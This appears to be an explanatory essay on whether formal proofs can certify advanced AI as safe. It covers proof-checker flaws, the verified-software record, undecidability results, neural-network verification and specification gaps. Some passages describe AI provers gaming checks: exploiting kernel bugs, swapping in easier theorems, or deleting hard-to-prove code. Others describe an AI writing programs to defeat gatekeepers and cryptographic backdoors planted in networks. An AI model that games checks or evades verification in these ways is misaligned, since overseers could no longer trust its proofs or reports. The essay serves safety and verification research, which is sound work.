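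Paulson (2026), who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got through a proof assistant's kernel. But the up-to-date nanoda would have caught the error in this case. The case therefore supports using a second checker, as long as the examiner keeps it current, but it also shows the limits of redundancy. If two checkers each accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. That calculation does not apply to an adversary who looks for a flaw in each checker and builds one proof that exploits both, which a superintelligent prover would presumably be good at.

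Other flaws were easier to contain. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but exploiting it required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz flaw got past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest, but according to the release notes from Lean (2026), the flaw Hulin found did not affect it.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short "proof" that exploits compiled code rather than Lean's kernel. Lean allows a proof to use the result of running a compiled program. When a text operation was used to cut a single character from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string but the compiled version returned the whole text, and the two results together yield a contradiction. An examiner can immediately see that the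 proof relies on compiled code by printing its axioms.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a single Lean command now rechecks a proof with several kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts holds in a standard model of set theory. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's logic, provided that the set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Errors in Lean's compiler or runtime (the support code that every compiled program uses) could still affect the kernel, so Breitner also had AI translate it into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

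This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But an error in the kernel would matter only if that particular proof depended on it, which is a much smaller risk than trusting the kernel with every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians ran the new checker on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge published in November 2026.

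Developers repaired these flaws within hours or days, and anyone can rerun old proofs on a repaired checker, so the flaws are poor grounds for rejecting formal proof altogether. A regulator could therefore publish a certificate and invite people to look for flaws in it for some months before anything depends on it. For a superintelligence, that period has to come before training, because finding a flaw afterwards may be too late.

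### Valid proofs of something else

An AI under pressure to produce an accepted proof can more easily prove a different statement than break the checker. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, calls this a particularly insidious fault. The model replaces the claim with an easier one and proves that, without showing that the two are equivalent. Every line of the proof is valid, and the error is in translating the English claim into a formal one.

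Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, which exists both as a written argument and as Lean code, has code that does not correspond to the written argument. The Lean theorem is still proved, but it does not establish that the written argument is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical English is harder, in a precise sense, than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Their result rules out a perfect general translator, though people can still compare a particular definition with what they meant by it. An official who has to judge a safety certificate should ask for the formal statement with a line-by-line explanation, and should not rely on any summary until somebody has compared the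 formal definitions with their intended meaning.

Opinions differ on how deliberate such failures are likely to be. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, which announces a bet on the question, a formal-methods researcher named Max expects models to exploit Lean's flaws because companies train them by rewarding accepted proofs, which keeps producing models that cheat. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without explicit instructions, and regards the apparent cases as publicity stunts. The examiner follows the same procedure either way, because a false theorem does as much damage if the prover came upon it by accident.

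### The record of verified software

Software that people verified by hand, before AI provers, has been used and attacked for years. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps programs separate from one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code behaves as an abstract description of the system requires. The program had 8,700 lines and the proof 200,000, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The original proof relied on the assumption that the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there but left the other assumptions in place.

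Compilers can be verified too. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed, translates C into machine code with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. The proofs are about eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ordinary compilers by generating random C programs and looking for wrong results. They found hundreds of bugs in the ordinary compilers and a few in CompCert, in parts that the proof did not then cover, such as the unverified front end that reads the source code. One CompCert bug came from its description of the processor, which did not limit a number that has to fit into 16 bits. After the developers fixed these bugs, tests using about six years of processor time found no program that CompCert translated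 wrongly.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against human attackers in its HACMS programme. Teams rebuilt critical software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using seL4 to keep the parts of the helicopter's mission computer separate. In a 2015 trial, the attackers started with control of one compartment and failed to reach the others in six weeks. This is encouraging for containing an AI, because the untrusted software was already inside and only a small part of the system had to be proved correct. But the attackers were only a handful of people working for a few weeks, and AI systems have since become very good at finding flaws.

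The most useful study for an examiner looked for bugs in software that already had proofs. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems (programs that keep data consistent across several computers): IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the operating system, for instance where it parses messages or saves data to disk. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers then built a testing kit for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. An examiner with a limited testing budget should spend it in the same places.

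A more recent test had a similar outcome. The blogger kirancodes attacked a version of the compression library zlib that AI had helped to verify in Lean. Over 105 million runs, the application code produced no memory errors, according to results quoted by jmason (2026). The attack did find two faults. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and it let an attacker stall the program. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof assumed to be correct.

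### Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented a project with the start-up Theorem that proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical proof takes 600,000 lines to cover 18,000 machine instructions.

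The project needed no new specifications. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds random bytes to the library to see whether it crashes. As Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain, the method turns each harness into a theorem:

1. The library and its harness become a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. Added checks make it crash on an invalid memory access instead of silently continuing.
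2. Theorem's software combines this program with a mathematical description of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, whose kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the procedure starts again with the repaired version.

The finished theorem covers every input below 64 megabytes, every response of the operating system that the model allows, and every memory layout. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could cover them all. Some harnesses check more than the absence of crashes, such as whether a file is unchanged after compression and decompression, and the proof then establishes those properties too. Claude produced proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some of these bugs appear only with inputs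 of tens of megabytes, which random testing rarely reaches. OpenNET mentions a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and a separate proof that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard.

Claude could change the program, so it could have cheated by removing whatever was hard to prove, leaving a library that could not crash. Anthropic and Theorem penalised, logged and audited every change, and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects. The examiner still needs to check whether a given copy of the library includes the repairs, because the theorem does not apply to copies without them.

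The trusted base is small for a project of this size. It contains the harness, the theorem statement, the model of the processor and operating system, the Rocq checker, and the computer the checker runs on. It doesn't include the C compiler, because the proof is about the compiler's output.

A theorem about a library can be true even though the library is faulty, because the proof may not cover all the ways programs use it. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads a stream of data in pieces. It should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the total size of the stream. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the two numbers are equal, so the proof succeeds. But any normal program could trigger the fault. For example, a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream goes 16 bytes past the end.

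Lim and colleagues then examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the harnesses use 22.1% of a library's functions. They had AI agents write replacement harnesses that make calls in any order the library's rules permit, and these use 89.3%. The new harnesses will be harder to prove, because the prover needs an invariant for everything that carries over from one call to the next. For the invented library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, and the faulty code violates it. Lim and colleagues have published the new harnesses as challenges for others to prove.

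Even such a proof would cover only programs that follow the library's rules. That is enough if a gatekeeper's own code calls the library and the AI supplies only data. If the AI can run its own code that calls the library directly, the proof no longer applies, because an AI trying to escape has no reason to follow the rules.

Most people also run these libraries on other processors. The security firm Zellic had already started on that problem in September. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof covering a complete run of a Linux program linked with the usual C library on x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers. Even the code that runs before the program itself is difficult to handle. One text-comparison routine takes 316 instructions there, against 14 in the simpler library on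 RISC-V. The theorem assumes one specific processor model and no outside interference, and it still holds if the program crashes during start-up. Like Anthropic and Theorem's model, Zellic's has only a single thread, meaning it runs one sequence of instructions at a time, whereas the servers that run a large AI do many things at once.

### The cost of proofs and an objection from 2024

For decades, cost was the standard reason for not verifying software. Building seL4 took about two person-years, and verifying it took twenty. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor also notes that the tools often do not exist and that people may not adopt verified code even after it is written.

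In 2024 critics of guaranteed-safe AI argued that AI would not remove these obstacles in time. They accepted that AI would help find proofs, but thought the main difficulties were in modelling and specification. They expected substantial help with those to come only from a superintelligence, if at all, which would be too late.

The part about timing has held up poorly for software. None of the systems behind the 2026 results is a superintelligence, so a country that had adopted the ban could have used them. An early report, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, describes a human acting as project manager for the proof. In February 2026 Theorem reported translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook on verification from Rocq into Lean with about two person-days of human work, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. That is about 350 times less work, though people had already organised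 the material for teaching. By September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported a proof of 13 million lines that Claude had written in 11 days, largely on its own. Computation has replaced much of the labour, but Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things that still have to come down.

AI has also helped with modelling, at least for computers. Zellic started its project in mid-September and had a working model of an x86 process by the end of October, with expert guidance. But a processor's rules are in its manual, and no comparable document exists for a human body or a society, so the 2024 objection still applies to modelling those.

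Lim and colleagues had agents extract the specifications from each library's code and documentation, then checked the results by hand. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which programs use to encrypt their internet traffic, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and a harness for them all would be too long for anyone to review properly.

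## Proving properties of the AI model itself

Checked proofs now cover libraries of thousands of machine instructions, but a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which no person wrote, rather than from the program that runs it. That program mostly multiplies tables of numbers, and a proof that it does so correctly would hold equally for a harmless model and a dangerous one. Verification of networks themselves has so far worked only on ones far smaller than the leading models. This is a better reason to doubt that the leading models can be proved safe than the mostly mistaken argument, made by some theorists, that mathematics forbids such proofs.

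### What undecidability rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write another program, D, that takes a program's text as input and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

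Henry Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Similar reasoning applies to safety. For any program M, one can build a new program that simulates M and then, if M stops, does something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops, so a perfect safety checker would also solve Turing's halting problem.

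Kang and Kim explain that a single input that breaks a program refutes the claim "no input breaks this program", and anybody can confirm this by running it. Testing can establish the claim only if it covers every possible input, so in practice a proof is needed. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18, so the program passes every feasible test, but nobody can certify it without proving the conjecture, which was still open in November 2026.

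A more intelligent tester does not remove this limit. Kang and Kim consider any computable method that proposes inputs, tries them, and gives up after a set number of attempts. They prove that every such method misses a flaw in infinitely many unsafe programs. A better method finds more flaws, but failing to find one never proves that a program is safe. If a developer reports that a superhuman AI attacked a model for a month and found nothing, the examiner should treat this as a test result, though perhaps a very good one.

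It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, even a completely general one. For example, an interpreter, which is a program that can run any other program, can be modified to skip a certain forbidden operation whenever the program it is running calls it. The interpreter can still carry out any computation, and nobody can predict in general which operations the programs it runs will call. But the proof that the interpreter never performs the forbidden operation is short, because the interpreter contains no instruction that performs it.

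### Four recent impossibility results

Four papers published between September 2025 and November 2026 draw stronger conclusions about AI. Steve Omohundro's standard reply to arguments from Turing's theorem is that nobody needs to decide whether arbitrary software is safe, because engineers can design their systems from the start so that they can be proved safe. How well this reply answers each paper depends on how that paper defines safety.

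*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. The paper calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. In the simplest version of the proof, a program asks the system whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system cannot answer yes, because that would be false, so the program does stop. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself can never say it. A similar result holds for systems that state probabilities, even if these only have to be within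 0.25 of the truth.

Omohundro's reply doesn't help here, because the theorem applies even to a system built with a proof of its truthfulness. But the theorem is no obstacle to lifting the ban. A truthful system can still do harm, so a certificate against harm would have to prove something other than truthfulness. The petition also defines superintelligence by its performance on *essentially* all cognitive tasks, and a system could easily meet that definition while giving no answer about programs written to contradict it. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

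*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) defines safety for a single decision. A record of the input, the output and the policy is compliant if the output satisfies the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a million random bits have a complexity of about a million, while a million zeros have a very low one. The paper's theorem is that, once n is large enough, a given theory cannot prove, for any record, that it is compliant and has a complexity above n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a proof, then print the record. Suppose the search program takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, which takes 20 bits to write down. Then about 10,020 bits could print a record that had been proved to need more than a million.

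Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity. This does not follow. The theory cannot prove that such a record is highly complex, but its complexity is irrelevant to safety. Suppose a car's camera delivers a million random-looking bits, the output is a speed of 40 km/h, and the policy sets a limit of 50 km/h. The record may be extremely complex, but certifying it takes one comparison. Hasan sensibly recommends that each decision come with its own proof, but if the conclusion were right, some compliant decisions would have no proof to attach.

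In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of a fixed, highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. "Completely" means that the algorithm approves every safe system. A safety property here is any property of the function a system computes that some programs have and others don't. Rice's theorem rules out an infallible and complete algorithm when the inputs are unlimited, and a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules one out for claims about all finite hardware configurations at once. For one fixed configuration such an algorithm exists, but in the worst case it needs an impractical amount of computation.

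The paper infers from this that a verifiably safe AGI is not an achievable engineering target. Omohundro has a good reply. An examiner needs a checker that never approves an unsafe system, and it doesn't matter if the checker also rejects safe systems submitted without a proof. The interpreter that skips a forbidden operation is as expressive as the paper requires of an AGI, and it has a proof of safety. The theorems do rule out a universal scanner that could give the right verdict on any finished system a regulator submitted.

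Pérez-Acle's paper is the most careful of the four. It asks what finite, machine-checkable evidence can establish about three separate rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| What the program publishes does not depend on a secret | No | No |
| The program eventually answers every request | No | No |

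Leaks are hard to confirm because an observer cannot tell whether a program has finished publishing or is merely slow. For each rule, every sound rulebook therefore fails to certify some compliant programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program. For the ban on a forbidden operation, the program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and performs the operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never certify this program, so the search never ends and the program is safe. In Pérez-Acle's trials, the program was less than a thousand characters longer than the checker that failed to certify it.

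A time limit on programs makes all three rules decidable. But any checker that is always right must then run for about the whole limit on some programs, so in the worst case it is no faster than running them in a sandbox.

Pérez-Acle agrees with Omohundro about what a gatekeeper can still achieve. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Proof-carrying code provides such a list, because the gatekeeper admits exactly the programs that arrive with valid proofs. In an experiment with 2.2 million random programs, trial runs of eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but runs of 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle rarely arises in ordinary programs but always arises in programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. A superintelligence might well write such programs,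 but it would gain nothing from them if the gatekeeper required proofs. It remains an open question whether the systems people want to build can come with proofs.

### Systems that modify themselves

A certificate covers a system as it was at the time of the proof, so it no longer applies if the system rewrites its own code or continues training. Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. For certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor will have the same safety status. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of keeping the same safety status after an update.

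The theorem covers only rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The paper goes further and concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a system known to be safe will stay safe after its next update. But the paper's own example contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

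The paper also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that no longer change what they compute. A designer can avoid this limit by choosing an update rule that never makes a safe program unsafe. For example, the current version may propose any successor, but a checker outside its control installs the successor only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. The first version meets the specification, and each later version has a proof, so by induction they all meet it, however much they differ. The argument is the same as for the water tank, with versions in place of minutes. An early design of this kind is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

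The checker and the specification must remain out of the system's reach, and the new version must not start until the check is finished. Gumbau Mezquita shows that a system that starts its new version early always acts for some time without a certificate. Waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage in a race, so a regulator would have to enforce it.

Self-modifying systems also face a logical difficulty. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A system that reasons in such a theory therefore cannot approve a successor just because the successor will act only on proofs in the same theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. People outside the system can avoid it by assuming that the theory is consistent, which they must do anyway to rely on any certificate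 based on a formal proof.

Gumbau Mezquita doubts that outside supervision can work at all, arguing that anything able to audit an AGI must be an AGI too and would need its own supervisor. But a proof checker only has to check a proof, not predict what the system will do.

Every training step updates a neural network's weights. To keep a certificate valid during training, a developer would need a new proof after each step, or one proof that covered every change the training method could make.

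### Bounding the output of a small network

Turing's and Rice's theorems do not rule out proofs about one pass through a neural network, because a pass always takes the same number of steps. These proofs are difficult because of the amount of computation they require. Most verifiers use bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value.

Take a network with one input, x, which lies between −2 and 2, and two neurons. Each neuron computes a sum and replaces it with 0 if it is negative:

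- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

The output is y = h₁ − h₂, and the specification is that y never exceeds 1.2. A verifier can proceed as follows:

1. **Ranges.** h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is too weak because it combines incompatible cases: h₁ reaches 2 only when x = 2, and then h₂ is 1, not 0.
2. **Straight lines.** Between −2 and 2, h₁ is never above x/2 + 1, and h₂ is never below (x − 1)/2. So y is at most x/2 + 1 − (x − 1)/2. The x cancels, which leaves 1.5. This is better, but still above 1.2.
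3. **Cases.** If x ≤ 0, both neurons give 0, so y = 0. If x > 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ is at least x − 1, so y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. In both cases y stays below 1.2.

The proof covers infinitely many inputs with a few lines of arithmetic. Larger networks are harder because a verifier may have to split on many neurons, treating on and off as separate cases, and each split can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons give up to 2^50 cases, about a million billion. The bounds also become looser from layer to layer, since each layer starts from the overestimates of the one before.

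### The reach of neural-network verification

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on GPUs. Claude wrote most of the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months, so AI is also making verifiers easier to build.

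The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has a trillion, about 7,000 times as many, and the leading American labs do not publish the sizes of their models. Even this comparison makes verifiers look more capable than they are, because the properties to be proved about many of the large networks are easy. One group includes networks of up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs. Transformers are much harder to verify. The benchmark designed for them contains two image classifiers with roughly 70,000 parameters each. Its proposers deliberately kept these networks shallow and narrow, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

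The properties are modest too. A typical one is local robustness, which means that the network's label for a given picture stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 of the full range. A proof of this covers only that picture and its close neighbours, and the label may still be wrong. Others require that a database component's prediction error stay within bounds, or that predicted flows in a power grid not break physical constraints by more than a tolerance. Verification is most useful where a few numbers describe the whole situation, as with controllers that have learned stability certificates and the collision-avoidance benchmark, whose networks have five inputs and 13,000 parameters.

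Language models lack this advantage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Harmful requests do not all resemble one known example, so proofs that each apply only to one prompt and those close to it would cover very little.

An examiner should also ask what evidence supports a verifier's answer of "proved". The competition's rules require a reported violation to be confirmed by running the network on the offending input. A report that a property holds is accepted unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, although the penalty for a wrong answer is fifteen times the reward for a right one. For a safety certificate, the verifier should produce a proof that an independent checker can verify, which some tools, such as Marabou, can do.

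Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while real chips round every result. An output very close to the limit can pass in the proof and fail on the machine. In earlier years the competition allowed counterexamples a small tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues note that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer allow any tolerance on the input, but the result in a borderline case can still depend on how the computation is done. A certificate should therefore leave a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

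### Statistical certificates for language models

Since bound propagation does not scale to large language models, some researchers certify them by sampling. In 2024 Isha Chaudhary and colleagues published a method for certifying how often a model gives biased answers. They define a distribution of prompts, draw some at random, and calculate an interval that contains the true rate with 95% confidence. The method needs no access to the model's weights. The same group later applied the idea to catastrophic answers in longer conversations. For the worst model, they certified that the probability of such an answer was at least 70%.

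Such certificates are good at showing that a model is unsafe. As evidence of safety, they belong at level 3 of the guaranteed-safe scale, with other randomly generated tests, because they hold only for the chosen distribution of prompts. An attacker can choose a prompt that the distribution almost never produces.

Erase-and-check, a defence that Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives a proof against certain attacks in which someone adds a string of apparent nonsense to the end of a harmful request to make a model comply. The method removes the last tokens of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags the original request as harmful, no added ending of up to, say, 20 tokens can hide it, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. But only testing can show whether the filter flags the original request, and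 it may miss a request in new wording.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its answers, might allow shorter proofs. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained tiny transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, in the main case four numbers from 0 to 63. One could prove such a network's accuracy by brute force, running it on all 64^4 inputs (about 16.8 million) and counting the correct answers. But because the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can bound how badly each of these steps could go wrong without running every input.

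Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covers. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the case in which they all have the same sign. A thousand random errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 0.3, but to 10 in the worst case. In a deep network, such allowances can quickly make the bound useless.

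The best-known successors also study very small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues examined networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers on a clock face, and bounded a type of layer that earlier explanations had treated as a black box. All these proofs concern average accuracy on tasks with a known right answer, whereas a proof for a superintelligence would have to cover the rare worst case on tasks where people may not know the right answer.

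The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is trying to replace proofs with "heuristic arguments", which treat unexplained parts of a network as unrelated unless someone shows otherwise. This would avoid adding up every worst case, but it would produce an estimate rather than a guarantee. Relying on that estimate would also be risky if someone had deliberately arranged the weights.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

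In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change a network's answer. Their first construction works for any classifier. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the answer changes if the fine details of the input contain a valid signature. Someone who can only query the network and doesn't have the key cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor.

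A person who studies the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction, for certain simple kinds of network, in which the trainer follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses its "random" numbers. Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient program can tell the resulting network from one trained with truly random numbers. The holder of the key can still change the network's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Both constructions rest on standard assumptions in cryptography.

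This theorem limits verification in a way that Turing's does not, because it applies to single finite networks and realistic computing times. Suppose an efficient verifier, given only the weights, could certify many honest networks as free of such backdoors without ever certifying a network that has one. It could then distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which this theorem rules out. An honest developer with only the weights could not efficiently find proofs that these networks lack such backdoors either. Omohundro's advice to design for proof still applies, but following it means choosing a different kind of network or training method.

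Examiners could also supply the random numbers and supervise the training, which would block the second construction. The certificate would then rest partly on evidence about how training went. For a superintelligence, the dishonest trainer could itself be an AI system, since AI systems may do much of the training work. The second construction does not cover large transformers, but in 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built transformers with backdoors. If the cryptography holds, testers cannot trigger these backdoors without the key, even with full access to the weights.

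### Turning the model into readable code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI extract a network's algorithm and rewrite it as proof-carrying code, which avoids some of these problems. A backdoor in the weights would matter only if the rewriting preserved it. In readable code, a signature check would be visible even to someone without the key. But if the extraction just copied large tables of numbers from the network into a program, a backdoor could survive in the tables, and the program would be no easier to verify than the network.

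Readable code therefore requires an understanding of the network, and two of the best-known interpretability teams have stopped aiming for a complete one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described how a Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of more direct use. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. That team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, which has proven difficult. It now prefers work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for problems that do not show in its written reasoning. Urgency also influenced the decision, so it does not show that full understanding is impossible, but it does mean that fewer people are working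 towards that understanding, which is what the plan needs most.

Other results are more hopeful. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses claims by the interpretability company Goodfire that individual neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. Goodfire reports that most neurons have a single recognisable role, and that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. If so little of the network matters at any one time, an extracted program might be much smaller than the original. But prediction error is an average, so a behaviour that appears in one prompt in a million hardly affects it, and backdoors are designed to be that rare.

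Extraction may work sooner for narrow skills, such as a controller with few inputs, than for a whole general model. If a developer presents extracted code, examiners can apply the methods for ordinary software. They should look first for large tables of numbers that nobody can explain. They also need to measure how much of the model's ability the code retains, because a program that reproduces only the parts people understand may be safe without being a superintelligence.

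## Checking whether the formal specification captures real harm

A sound proof about the right system can still leave a specification gap, a difference between what the specification forbids and what would do harm. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) acknowledges this limit for a scheme in which AI agents attach a proof of compliance to actions such as approving an invoice. People have to look for the gap themselves, and for a superintelligence they would have to do so before the system exists.

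### The scale of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

| Level | Specification | State today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Common |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by their intuitions and preferences | Common for chatbots |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | In use, for example where a written list of principles guides training |
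| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Routine for controllers and verified software |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Research prototypes |
| 5 | A formal specification that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | Beginning, for software libraries |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Partial attempts only |
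| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in every context | Does not exist |

Levels 1 and 2 cover almost anything people care about but are too vague for a proof. Level 3 is precise enough, but each rule covers very little. A certificate that could help lift the ban needs the breadth of level 6 and the precision of level 3.

The rule "never give harmful advice" is hard to turn into a formal specification that captures real harm, because the harm depends on who follows the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a weaker rule, that the AI never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. They are more hopeful about rules for whole systems. For example, an engineer can specify that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can write down what it means to recognise one correctly in a camera image.

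### A formal definition of harm

The most direct route to level 6 is to define harm itself. The philosopher Ben Bradley had called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved ones. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to rescue it. (Halpern is also a co-author of the guaranteed-safe framework.) They describe a situation by variables and by equations that determine each variable from others. The outcome has a utility for the person concerned, from 0 to 1. There is also a default utility, a benchmark that whoever builds the model has to choose. An action harms the person if two clauses hold:

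- **H1.** The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
- **H2.** There was an alternative action such that taking the actual one, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The action *strictly* harms the person if a further clause holds for the same alternative:

- **H3.** The outcome that would really have followed from the alternative is at least as good as the actual one.

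"Caused" has a technical meaning in H2. To test for it, one switches to the alternative action while holding some other variables at their actual values, if necessary. H2 is satisfied if the better outcome then follows.

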